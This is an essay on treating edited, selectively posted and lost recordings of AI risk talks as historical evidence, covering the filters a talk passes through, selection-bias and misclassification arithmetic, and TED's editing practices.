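# Edited, Selectively Posted and Lost Recordings of AI Risk Talks as Historical Evidence

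## From a spoken talk to the video a historian finds

Historians of AI safety often use videos of talks to establish how people argued for AI risk in a given year. Such a video is a copy, often of another copy. Other people chose the speaker, filmed the talk, edited the footage, posted it online and transcribed it, and material could be lost or changed at each step. Source criticism means examining who made a source, who altered it and how it reached the present before relying on its contents. Scholars developed its rules for manuscripts and charters, and those rules apply to conference videos with little adjustment.

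The argument for AI risk is roughly that machines may come to exceed human abilities in most fields, perhaps quickly if they can improve their own design, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that such a machine pursues the goals its makers intended. A machine with some other goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal, and people might then lose control of it for good. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, which Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, defines as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". The argument developed over decades. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, credits I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 and gives 2008 as the date of Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop. *Why They Disagree*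 (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) collects replies to the argument from podcast guests. Common ones include that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, and that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm because it is designed rather than evolved.

Talks are useful to historians partly because papers and books leave gaps in the record. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with people in the field, which the interviewer conducted because many of the field's ideas "are not written down anywhere". The gap is wider for the case against AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any academic publications that develop this case systematically, although critics often make it in the media.

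Talks also have merits of their own. A talk usually has a firm date and a known audience, so a historian can compare what a speaker told transhumanists (people who want to use technology to enhance human beings) in 2007 with what the same speaker told a business audience in 2015. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the field loosened its ties to transhumanism and entered the mainstream between those dates. A recording also preserves emphasis and tone, such as which step of an argument the speaker hurried over and which one they joked about. It may include answers to questions, where the speaker has to deal with an objection that an author could have left out of a paper. None of this shows what the speaker privately believed, only what they chose to say to that audience on that day.

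### The path of one talk

Suppose a computer scientist speaks about AI risk for forty minutes at a technology conference in 2015, then takes questions for fifteen minutes. Before a historian sees the video, the talk passes through several filters, steps at which material can be lost or changed.

Organizers determine which arguments reach a stage by choosing whom to invite, though this happens before the talk and so is not strictly a filter on what the speaker said. They look for speakers they have heard of and who can keep an audience's attention. *Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (Sugimoto, Work and colleagues, 2016) reports that academics are a minority among presenters at TED, the conference organization known for short filmed talks. A historian who treated TED's speakers as a cross-section of researchers would therefore be mistaken even if every recording were perfect.

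The next stage is recording, which may not happen because the organizers film only the main hall or the speaker declines. If the talk is filmed, the camera may point at the speaker and miss the slides, and a lapel microphone picks up the speaker's answers far better than the audience's questions. The live recording is the footage as captured or streamed at the event.

The organizers then choose what to post. They may hold thirty recordings and release twelve, and some speakers may refuse permission. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* reports a similar loss in a series of 97 interviews with AI researchers. The interviewer released transcripts for everyone who gave permission, 83 in all. The other 14, about one in seven, are not public. Nobody outside the project can tell whether those who refused were more or less worried about AI than the rest, so the direction of any bias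 is unknown.

Editing turns the live recording into the posted version. Suppose our speaker offered a ten per cent chance of disaster and added, after some hesitation, that the number was close to a guess. An editor trimming hesitations could easily cut the qualification too, making the speaker sound more confident than they did on stage. Editors also shorten and reorder talks, cover cuts with slides and drop the audience's questions. Koçak and colleagues reconstructed the chains of premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI, and 76 per cent of them relied on at least one premise the speaker had never stated. They note that a facilitator can probe for such assumptions in a live discussion, but nobody can do so with archived text. Audience members do some of that probing, so when an editor cuts their questions, the historian loses premises that the exchange might have revealed.

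Whoever uploads the video gives it a title, a description and a date. A talk listed in the conference programme as covering open problems in machine learning may be uploaded under a headline about the end of humanity. The date on the page is normally the upload date, so a talk given in 2015 and posted in 2017 can look like a response to events that happened after it was given. Researchers who rely on these labels also take on their errors. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorted a curated set of YouTube videos into themes using their metadata and placed 23 under ethical and existential risks. That count reflects how uploaders presented the videos, and only indirectly what anyone said in them.

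Hosting, unlike the earlier steps, is ongoing. The host, the site that stores and serves the video, may close or change its addresses, and the uploader may delete the video or make it private. In *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) describe YouTube as an accidental archive that holds an enormous record of human life, but whose owner runs it to gain attention and accepts no duty to preserve anything. Scholars still rely on such hosts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) includes a 2019 podcast interview with a web address in its references, alongside articles and technical reports. If the address stops working, a reader can still see that the interview took place but may be unable to check what was said.

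A person may transcribe a talk by hand, or a program may use automatic speech recognition (ASR), the technology behind YouTube's automatic captions. ASR can mishear a technical term, drop a "not", or produce fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. Human transcribers may keep the false starts and laughter for a verbatim transcript or remove them to make the text easier to read. Even a perfect transcript of the audio can lack much of the argument if the speaker relied on slides. *AI Alignment YouTube Playlists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects 582 videos for machine transcription and puts 366 of them on a separate list because they are heavy on slides.

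The last filter is search, which can miss a talk even when it is publicly available. Historians now depend on keyword searches "shaped by algorithms they rarely understand", according to *The Transformation of Historical Research in the Digital Age*. Recommendations drive almost three-quarters of YouTube's traffic, according to a figure Zuckerman and McGrady cite. The company has a financial reason to recommend what people are already watching. Errors in captions also carry over into search. If the captions garble the word "alignment", a search of transcripts for that word will miss the talk.

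### What to ask of a copy

Utrecht University's *History Research Guide* divides source criticism into external criticism, which deals with the document as an object, and internal criticism, which deals with its content. External criticism covers whether the supposed author, date and place are right, whether the text is original or borrowed, and, if the document is a copy, what the original wording was. Internal criticism covers what the words meant at the time, whether the author knew the subject at first hand, and what motives were at work. The guide says that most historians will seldom need external criticism, but that advice is misleading for posted talks. Although forgery may be rare, almost every video online is a copy, so historians routinely need to establish the original wording.

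In practice, the external questions reduce to who made this copy, when, for whom, from what, and what is missing from it. For the imaginary 2015 talk, perhaps the conference's media team made the video two years later for a general online audience, using footage from a single camera and leaving out the audience's questions. Those answers would tell a historian that the video is decent evidence of the speaker's main argument but very poor evidence of how the audience received the talk.

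Some producers make these questions easy to answer. Filan's podcast site names its successive audio editors and the months in which each worked, as well as a person who has helped with transcription since August 2022. The question "for whom" is harder. When Carnegie Mellon University released an archive of video interviews with 22 AI scholars, one of its makers said that it was "not a history project" and that the interviewees were talking about the future. A historian can still use the archive, keeping in mind that its makers didn't set out to ask what the scholars had thought ten years earlier.

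The hardest question can be what a published record was edited from. In the University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories*, a set of interviews recorded in 2024 with Geoffrey Hinton and others, each interviewee checked and corrected the transcript before publication. This removes mishearings but also lets speakers improve on what they said. The project posted audio beside the text for six of the seven interviews, so anyone can compare the two. David Willshaw's interview has only a transcript, so readers cannot tell whether he corrected mishearings or changed what he had said.

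This difficulty predates online video. David Boder recorded interviews on magnetic wire in 1946 to preserve the history of the Holocaust, and the public got access to them as digital files on a website in 2009. DARIAH's *David Boder* (2021), a notice from the European research network for the digital humanities, presents a lesson in source criticism based on their move from wire to web. A companion lesson, DARIAH-Campus' *From the Archival to the Digital Turn*, warns that a source goes through so many processes before it reaches the screen that historians may lose touch with its original context.

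### Absent, altered, wrongly transcribed or labelled

Recordings of talks can be edited, selectively posted or lost. It is useful to distinguish these three faults in the record because a remedy for one does not fix the others.

An absent talk is one that nobody filmed, or posted, or kept online. A historian can't discover it by watching the surviving videos, however carefully, and needs outside evidence such as a printed programme, a speaker's list of engagements or a blog post by someone in the audience. Absent talks most weaken claims about the whole body of talks, such as the claim that most speakers in 2012 expected a sudden takeoff.

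An altered recording is one in which an editor has cut, moved or added something. These changes make claims about that one speaker less reliable, especially claims that the speaker failed to mention something. A historian can compare the recording with another version, such as the live recording, an attendee's phone video or the speaker's notes. A visible jump in the picture shows that an editor made a cut, but not what was removed.

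In the remaining case the recording is intact but the text or label attached to it is wrong. This is the easiest fault to repair. The historian can check a doubtful word by playing the passage, and can usually check a doubtful date or title against the programme. The fault is also easy to overlook, since people who search thousands of transcripts by computer do not play the passages.

Different filters tend to produce different faults, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

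| Filter | Usual fault | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Absent | Speaker lists; organizers' accounts of how they choose |
| Recording | Absent, or altered where questions are inaudible | Programmes; notes by people who attended |
| Choice to post | Absent | Lists of posted talks set against programmes; counts of permissions |
| Editing | Altered | Producers' accounts of their editing; live recording set against posted version |
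| Titling | Wrongly labelled | Programme title and date set against the upload page |
| Hosting | Absent | Reports of withdrawals; measurements of how many links have failed |
| Transcription | Wrongly transcribed | Tests of ASR against careful human transcripts; the audio itself |
| Search | Present but unseen | Results from several search routes; stated rules for what a list includes |

These kinds of evidence differ in what they can show. An organizer's account of its editing covers every talk it posts, but it describes a policy that an editor may not have followed for a particular talk. Comparing two versions of a talk shows how that talk was changed, but reveals little about other talks. Counts of missing talks or dead links measure how much has been lost. They are evidence of bias only if someone can show that talks with a certain feature, such as a pessimistic forecast, survived at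 a different rate from the others.

### Research on the recordings so far

There is no known systematic study of AI risk talks as a body of recordings, though one may exist. Research on public discussion of AI at scale "remains relatively small", according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), and one of its main examples, an analysis of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, used print.

The closest study is by Koçak and colleagues and covers one podcast. In a version revised in September 2026, they used language models to extract each guest's reasoning from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They used official transcripts where these existed and filled the gaps with the speech recognition tools TurboScribe and Whisper. Two human reviewers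 checked 200 of the extracted reasoning chains and found no invented content. That is a good result for the extraction, but the check did not test the accuracy of the transcripts.

Koçak and colleagues were studying disagreement, not the filters, but the filters affect what a historian can conclude from their numbers. The balance of 106 to 87 describes the people one host invited and who accepted. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, and the researchers suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. That may well be right, but the host could equally have picked pessimists who argue at length.

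Some collections of talks have been assembled for other purposes. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) lists 457 audio transcripts from two YouTube playlists in a dataset of more than 53 million words. If these are the playlists described on LessWrong, which seems likely, there might be fewer transcripts than the 582 videos because some transcriptions failed or some videos were added later. Either way, the transcripts came from one person's selection of what was online at the time.

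Zuckerman and McGrady propose avoiding such selections by drawing videos from YouTube at random. This suits their subject, everyday life, because YouTube has a vast number of videos of it. AI risk talks are so rare on YouTube that a random sample of workable size would probably contain none, and no sample from a hosting site can include a talk that was never uploaded there. The historian of AI risk has to start with a list of the talks that people gave, and then find out what became of each.

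## How selection changes what the surviving talks seem to show

A historian who counts the surviving AI risk talks from a given year counts only those that passed through the filters. If the filters remove some kinds of talk more often than others, the count will be misleading, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the error.

Take the claim that a certain share of talks argued that AI could drive humanity extinct. Let p be the true share of talks that made this argument. Let a be the chance that such a talk survives in a form the historian can find, and b the chance that any other talk does. As a fraction of all talks, pa argued for extinction risk and survived, while (1 − p)b did not argue for it and survived. The historian sees only these survivors, so

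observed share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose speakers gave 100 talks, and 40 of them argued that AI poses an extinction risk. If recordings survive for half of those 40 and for 80 per cent of the other 60, a historian will find 20 extinction talks and 48 others. Extinction talks would then make up about 29 per cent of the surviving recordings, compared with 40 per cent of the talks given.

The result is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of talks with the feature divided by the number without it:

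observed odds = true odds × a/b.

The term a/b is the selection ratio. In the example it is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and it turns true odds of 40 to 60 into observed odds of 20 to 48. A ratio below 1 makes extinction talks look rarer than they were, and one above 1 makes them look more common. Heavy losses don't prove bias, because the distortion depends on this ratio and not on how many recordings survive. If the survival chances were 5 and 8 per cent instead of 50 and 80, the historian would have a tenth as many videos but should still expect about 29 per cent of them to argue for extinction risk.

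Medical researchers can apply this arithmetic to real counts because they sometimes have a list of every trial. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* reports that of 238 completed psychiatric trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, 86 (36 per cent) were positive. Researchers published 86 per cent of the positive trials and 53 per cent of the negative ones, a selection ratio of about 1.6. Someone who read only the journals would have found that about 48 per cent of the trials were positive.

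### Filters in sequence

A talk's chance of surviving several filters is the product of its chances at each one, so selection ratios also multiply, provided each ratio describes the talks that got through the earlier filters. Suppose posting, hosting and search each have a ratio of 0.8, which would be hard to notice in any one of them. Their combined ratio is about 0.51, which makes a true share of 40 per cent appear to be 25 per cent. Filters can also cancel out. If organizers hesitate to post alarming talks but a search engine is more likely to return them, ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 leave the share unchanged.

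Antidepressant research offers an unusually complete example. Drug companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, could follow 105 trials through to publication and citation. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but only 25 of the others were, a selection ratio of about 0.49 for negative results. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive, because the published papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Most of the remaining 15 contained spin, wording that suggests a benefit the main result did not support. Only four of the 77 published trials, or 5 per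 cent, were reported unambiguously as showing that the drug had done no better than a placebo, although the FDA had considered about half of the original 105 negative or questionable.

Unpublished trials correspond to missing talks, and trials with swapped outcomes to altered talks. A historian who counted only missing talks would measure part of the distortion and could mistake it for the whole. De Vries and colleagues also looked at psychotherapy, where the same biases were harder to detect and separate because there was no standard register of trials. Historians of AI risk talks mostly face the same problem, except where a conference programme survives.

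### A trend without a change of opinion

Selection can also create a trend. In the invented figures below, 40 per cent of talks argue for extinction risk every year, but the selection ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. Perhaps organizers grow more willing to post such talks as the subject becomes respectable.

| Year (illustrative) | True share | Selection ratio | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |
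| 2011 | 40% | 0.6 | 29% |
| 2014 | 40% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2017 | 40% | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| 2020 | 40% | 1 | 40% |

A historian who carefully watched every surviving video would conclude that speakers had become more pessimistic over twelve years. A constant bias distorts the trend less. If the true share had risen from 20 to 40 per cent while the ratio stayed at 0.5, the observed share would have risen from 11 to 25 per cent. Both observed shares are too low, but the direction is right and the odds grow by the correct factor, about 2.7.

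Trends in the number of talks are less reliable than trends in the share, since losing old talks of every kind at the same rate distorts the number but not the share. Search engines can produce the same distortion even when nothing has been deleted. *Multiple Presents* (2009) counted search results for "frankenfood" and similar terms by month for 2003, and Google's totals for the first ten months kept falling as time passed. Anyone who searched only once would have seen interest appear to rise towards the date of the search. YouTube's search tool for researchers has a similar problem. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by design?*, ran eleven queries through it every week for six months and found "severe temporal decay" in the videos it returned. Horta Ribeiro and West (2020), in *YouNiverse*, a collection of data on 72.9 million videos, found that about half of the videos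 dated from 2018 or 2019. They attributed this partly to YouTube's growth, but warned that deletions of older videos could have skewed the collection towards recent ones.

Search may distort shares as well. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, repeated identical searches through the same YouTube tool every five days for twelve weeks. For some topics, only about 46 per cent of the videos in the last set of results had also been in the first. Deletions could not explain this, because videos missing from earlier results also appeared. The tool returned shorter videos and those with more likes more often, although the measured features explained little of the variation. If, for example, people worried about AI tend to give hour-long lectures while their critics appear in five-minute clips, search alone would push the selection ratio for worried talks below 1.

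### Random loss and loss linked to content

When recordings are lost at random, the only harm is that less is left to study. Suppose 40 of 100 talks argued for extinction risk, and a disk failure destroys 50 of the 100 at random. About 19 times in 20, the share of surviving talks that argue for extinction risk will fall between 30 and 50 per cent. If only 20 talks survive, the range widens to between about 20 and 60 per cent. The observed share is as likely to be too high as too low, and the error shrinks as more talks are recovered.

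The statistician Donald Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the general conditions for ignoring the cause of a loss, including that the data be "missing at random". The phrase is misleading because it covers more than pure accidents. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online statistics textbook, explains the distinctions with a weighing scale. If the batteries die, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has noted the surface each time, the readings are missing at random, because the losses on each type of surface are still accidental. If the scale wears out unnoticed and the heavier objects are weighed later, the readings are missing not at random and the recorded weights are distorted. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complained that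 statisticians had used the term inconsistently, so a historian who invokes it should state their assumptions.

A conference programme can help historians correct for uneven filming. Suppose a conference has 50 talks in a main hall and 50 in a side room. The organizers film 40 talks in the hall, 12 of which argue that AI poses an extinction risk, and 10 in the side room, 5 of which do. That is 17 of the 50 filmed talks, or 34 per cent. But the programme lists the room for every talk, so a historian can calculate the share for each room (30 and 50 per cent) and average the two, since each room held half the talks. This gives 40 per cent. Horta Ribeiro and West use the same principle when they give more weight to YouTube channels from parts of the popularity ranking that their collection covers thinly. The correction works only if, within each room, the decision to film didn't depend on what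 the speaker said. It can't help if speakers with frightening forecasts asked the crew to switch off the camera.

Finding more videos does not cure loss linked to content. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error in an average, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reviews. The error is the product of three terms:

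- the correlation between having the feature and being in the record;
- the square root of the number of missing cases divided by the number of surviving ones;
- the standard deviation of the feature in the whole population.

For the 68 survivors in the opening example, the three factors are −0.315, 0.686 and 0.490. Their product is −0.106, which is the gap between the survivors' 29.4 per cent and the true 40 per cent. A random sample of 18 of the 100 talks would typically come about as close to the true figure as those 68 do.

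Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that this framework is suited only to estimating a figure for a whole population and does not account for measurement error. Both limits matter to historians, who may care more about a trend than a level and who make many measurement errors when they sort talks by searching transcripts.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

A historian who knows how many talks are missing can put limits on the share of all talks with a given feature, without knowing why the missing ones were lost or withheld. The economist Charles Manski developed the method in 1989. Molinari (2020) retells his example in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. Researchers interview homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but they can find only some of them again. They calculate the share once as if everyone they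 lost now had a home and once as if none did, and the true share must lie between the two results.

Suppose a programme lists 40 talks on AI risk, 25 survive, and 10 of those warn of extinction. If none of the 15 missing talks did so, the true share is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. If all of them did, it is 25 out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. The range is 37.5 percentage points wide, which equals the share of talks that are missing. It would be just as wide with 400 programmed talks and 250 survivors. As Molinari stresses, solving this kind of problem takes better data with fewer gaps, not a bigger sample. If attendees' notes establish what the speakers argued in 6 of the 15 missing talks, and 4 of those warned of extinction, the range narrows to between 35 and 57.5 per cent.

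The same calculation works for the 97 interviews with AI researchers, 83 of which are public. For any feature counted in the public transcripts, the worst-case range for its share of the full set is about 14 percentage points wide.

Such ranges can be criticised as too wide to be of use, but reporting 40 per cent, the share among the surviving talks, would mean assuming that the missing talks resemble the rest. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible for data that researchers have passively observed, and Molinari points out that the data cannot refute it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recounts that Cochran, with Mosteller and Tukey, suggested a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954 but later dismissed the resulting figures as too large.

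Wide ranges can still settle some questions. If 36 of 40 talks survive from a later conference and 28 of them are extinction talks, the true share there is between 70 and 80 per cent. That is higher than any share possible at the earlier conference, so the share rose between the two, whatever the missing speakers said. The bounds also limit the selection ratio. At the earlier conference, 25 of 40 talks survive and 10 of them are extinction talks, so the ratio must have been between 0.4 and 2. Extinction talks there cannot have been five times less likely to survive than others.

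A historian can also make an assumption that is weaker than random loss but stronger than none at all. For example, there might be reason to think that extinction talks were less likely to survive than others, but at least half as likely. Dividing the observed odds of 10 to 15 by ratios from 1 down to 0.5 gives a true share between 40 and 57 per cent. This answer is more useful, but only to readers who accept the reasoning behind the ratio. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger.

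### Keyword searches of faulty transcripts

So far the historian has been able to tell which surviving talks argue for extinction risk. With hundreds of videos they may instead search the transcripts for a word such as "extinction", and the search will make mistakes. It misses talks where the software misheard the word or the speaker made the argument in other terms. It also picks up talks about dinosaurs. Sensitivity is the proportion of genuine cases that a search finds, and specificity is the proportion of other talks that it correctly leaves out. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave a correction for medical tests in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to use it:

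true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a search flags 60 of 200 transcripts, or 30 per cent, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is 0.25/0.65, about 38 per cent, or 77 talks. The search found 54 of those and wrongly flagged 6 others. The corrected share covers only the surviving talks. If the selection ratio was 0.625, dividing the corrected odds by it gives a true share of 50 per cent among all talks, compared with the 30 per cent that the search flagged.

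To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the historian has to listen to a sample of talks, including some the search did not flag. A small sample can leave the answer very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV rate of 5.3 per cent among pregnant women in East Africa to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people. The formula can also give impossible results. If a search flags 3 per cent of transcripts and the historian believes its specificity is 0.95, the corrected share is negative, so that specificity must be wrong for the collection.

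Error rates may also differ between groups of talks, in which case Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group separately. For historians, the important groups are periods. If 40 per cent of talks warn of extinction in every year, but better audio and captions raise a search's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of talks it flags rises from 23 to 39 per cent. This rise is another false trend, and it would appear even if every talk had survived.

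### One talk, several uploads

Fans and other channels often repost popular talks. If five of the 10 surviving extinction talks have a second upload and none of the other 15 talks do, extinction talks account for 15 of the 30 videos, or 50 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the talks. Counting videos also makes the collection look larger than it is.

Duplicate reports have caused the same mistake in medicine. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) examined 84 published reports of trials of ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery, and found that they described only 70 trials. Researchers had tended to republish the trials with the best results. When every report was counted, doctors appeared to need to treat 4.9 patients to spare one from vomiting, but without the duplicates the figure was 6.4. The duplicates therefore made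 the drug look 23 per cent more effective than it was. They were hard to spot because some had entirely different authors, appeared in another language or mixed old data with new. Retitled clips and dubbed versions of talks are hard to recognise as duplicates for similar reasons.

*How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes the remedy in medicine, which is to count each study once however many reports there are. Counting each talk once is the equivalent, but a speaker may give nearly the same talk at ten conferences. A study of what conference audiences heard would count all ten deliveries, while a study of how many people held a view would count the speaker once. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) describes a related problem with Google's digitized books. The collection is like a library with one copy of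 each book, so a single prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase whether or not many people read it. For a study of what the public watched online, re-uploads are also evidence.

### Estimating the survival chances

These formulas don't give the values of a and b, and neither do the surviving talks, because nobody can tell from 20 surviving extinction talks whether speakers gave 25 or 200. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when the chance of observing something depends on what it is, researchers generally cannot determine that chance from observed data alone. Estimates of a and b have to come from outside evidence, such as programmes and link checks.

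Outside sources are also selective, including the Internet Archive's saved web pages, which are an obvious place to look for vanished videos. *TUBE-CENSUS* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) used these pages to list more than 106 million YouTube channels. It found that the archive had saved the pages of popular channels more often, and that some of the biases in the archive's collection are opaque. A historian who used the archive to estimate how many talks had vanished would probably learn more about well-known speakers than obscure ones.

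Even without an estimate of the selection, a historian can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a finding. In the opening example, where 20 of the 68 surviving talks argue for extinction risk, such talks could have been a majority only if their chance of surviving was less than 0.42 times that of the others. That would be a strong bias, and anyone who alleges it should be able to say which filter caused it. The Lex Fridman Podcast figures are much less secure. If opinion were evenly balanced, a selection ratio of only 1.22 would produce the podcast's 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and a host's mild preference for worried guests could easily account for that.

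## What TED says about how it edits and chooses talks

The people who film, edit and post talks are one outside source of evidence about what has been lost or cut. TED staff have described their work in trade interviews, advice to other editors, rules for affiliated events and replies to speakers who complained.

The people who edit TED's talks know best how the editing is done, but they also have their employer's reputation to protect. Their statements are therefore stronger evidence when they are awkward for TED or were made before anyone had complained. The intended audience also matters, because an editor talking to other editors has reason to stress the skill involved, while TED has reason to play down the same work in public.

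### From eight cameras to one video

The fullest account comes from Michael Glass, then TED's director of film and video, in *A Shift to FCPX Keeps the Virally Famous Talks in Constant Rotation*, a 2014 article in the trade magazine StudioDaily. His team filmed with about eight cameras, and never fewer than four. After each session of five to seven talks, staff copied the footage to shared storage and marked out the individual talks. An editor then received a package that included notes from the speaker and from TED's producers, whom TED calls curators.

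A crew also mixed a live version during the conference, switching between cameras as the speaker talked. The editors instead took the separate recording from each camera and started again at the first frame, as if cutting a short film. Glass put the work at eight to twelve hours per talk. That is roughly half an hour of editing for each minute of an 18-minute talk. Some talks got a "sprint version" overnight, and others waited up to four months for editing to begin.

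Editors cut greetings and any reference to the previous speaker, because Glass wanted talks to start strongly. They also removed spilled water, ums and ers, and moments when speakers "get hung up on a detail". Glass said that "nine times out of ten" such cuts did not change the overall feel of what the speaker was getting at. He wasn't citing a measurement, but he did allow for exceptions. These matter because an editor may cut something as a digression that someone else would consider an important qualification.

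Editors had the speaker's original slides too, and sometimes reworked them to be clearer and more dynamic. In another 2014 interview, FCP Cafe's *TED Cuts in FCPX*, Glass apparently said that the team would frequently replace the slides on the screen behind the speaker, either because the projection was too dim or because the editors wanted to split a slide into parts and animate it. The podcast's transcript is machine-generated, with sentences out of order and no speakers' names, so the remark needs checking against the audio before anyone relies on it.

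According to that transcript, TED also recorded the live mix it sent to people watching outside the theatre, so a less edited version of a talk may exist. TED's software took the speaker's name and the place and date of the event from a database and added them to the finished video. A date shown in the video this way should be the date of the talk, unlike the upload date on a web page.

Glass said he would like viewers not to notice all this work. Kari Mulholland, one of TED's editors, explained how to hide it in *10 tips for editing video in a thoughtful, compelling way*. An editor can remove an "um" by switching camera angles at that moment, while the speaker is moving. If a gesture begins in one shot and ends in the next, the viewer follows the hand and doesn't notice the cut, according to the copy of her advice in supermaxu's *Video Editing Tips From TED Talk* (2014). She recommended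 close-ups and medium shots over wide ones, and told editors to choose the angle that would best "reconstruct each moment". In making these choices, she had to balance the speaker's intent against "the expectations of the web audience".

A smooth video is therefore no evidence that a talk is complete, and a change of camera may or may not conceal a cut.

### "Lightly but carefully"

TED describes the same work more mildly in public. It says that it edits most talks "lightly but carefully", that its editors usually remove the opening chatter and excessive ums and uhs, and that "we won't distort the speaker's meaning with our edit". This wording appears in This Old House's *How To Do Ted Talk*, an undated page of copied snippets on a home-improvement site, so a historian should find TED's original before quoting it as current policy. The wording is probably genuine, since the page's estimate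 of about a full day to edit an 18-minute talk agrees with Glass.

The two accounts of TED's editing differ mainly in tone. An editor could spend a day on an 18-minute talk and remove few words, because much of the work may go into other things, such as camera angles, pacing and slides. TED doesn't say how many words it removes, and "most" allows for some talks being cut more heavily or not at all.

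The promise not to distort meaning is harder to assess, because viewers normally have only the edited talk and can't compare it with the original. The promise is good evidence of what TED intends. Speakers provide some protection, since they send notes and could object to a bad cut. But a speaker may be glad to lose a clumsy concession that a historian would have liked to keep. TED treats editing by others as risky. A 2020 copy of its usage policy forbids anyone else to edit its talks, a rule TED calls "essential for preserving the integrity of the speaker's ideas".

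### Rules for TEDx, and what has changed since 2014

TEDx events are local conferences that volunteers and other organizers run independently under a TED licence. The organizers edit their own videos, following guidance from TED. In 2025 TED's *Video editing* still told them to remove opening salutations, begin with the most engaging line possible and rely mainly on a medium close-up. Editors were to make each talk a "dynamic, individual article" rather than a record of the event. Organizers also had to confirm before uploading that they had the rights to every image, clip and piece of music. If a speaker showed a scene from a film about killer robots, the online video might well omit it.

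Another page of advice from 2025 covers speakers who depart from the script that the organizers have checked for accuracy. TED suggests that organizers consider editing the video "to remove concerning sections" or adding text to the introduction or description. Organizers may also withhold a talk that breaks the guidelines. TED can publish a talk with an editor's note, hide it from search results or, in extreme cases, refuse to publish it or take it down.

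TED has a good reason for this advice, since it worries about false medical claims, among other things, and a talk that promises a cure can hurt people. Still, the advice lets organizers cut a passage because of what the speaker said, a kind of edit Glass never described. Forecasts about AI are hard to fact-check because nobody can document the future. If a speaker went off an agreed script to say that AI would probably kill everyone within ten years, an organizer could reasonably regard that as a concerning section. If the organizer cut it, historians would lose an unrehearsed remark, perhaps the frankest one in the talk.

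The same guidance can add caution to a talk as well as remove it. TED advises organizers to replace words such as "most" and "always" with "many" and "often", and to have speakers say when research is at an early stage. A hedge in a TEDx talk may therefore have come from a volunteer organizer rather than the speaker.

Judging by these rules, the style Glass described was still in use eleven years later. But the rules are for TEDx, and TED does not appear to have published an equally detailed account of its own editing room since 2014. The number of cameras and the hours per talk may have changed. TED does now use AI to dub talks into other languages, matching the speaker's voice and lip movements. Historians should treat these versions as translations, even though the face and voice seem to be the speaker's own.

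### What such editing could do to a talk about AI risk

None of these accounts discusses talks about AI, so the effect of editing on those talks as evidence has to be inferred. The most likely effect is that speakers sound surer than they were, even when the editor keeps every qualification. If a speaker said that AI "will, well, could" escape human control, the edited recording might keep only the "could", which preserves the considered claim but hides that the speaker first said "will". Speaking coaches prepare clients for this kind of editing. Connect to Compel's *ACE YOUR TED TALK DELIVERY* tells speakers who stumble over a line to pause and repeat the whole line, so that the editor can make a clean cut.

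This editing affects optimists and pessimists alike, so it doesn't necessarily change the share of posted talks that warn of disaster, but it does make comparisons between venues unreliable. Suppose two researchers both give AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and stammer equally as they say it. One speaks at a university that posts the raw recording and the other at TED. Viewers would probably think the TED speaker was more confident. If worried researchers moved from universities to TED over a decade, they would seem to grow more certain even if their views hadn't changed.

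Cutting references to earlier speakers can also hide that one talk was a reply to another. If a roboticist tells the audience that fears about AI are overblown and the next speaker begins by answering her, that answer would be among the first cuts under the practice Glass described. Online, the two talks would look unrelated, and a historian would miss the exchange. The session's running order would at least show that the second speaker had probably heard the first.

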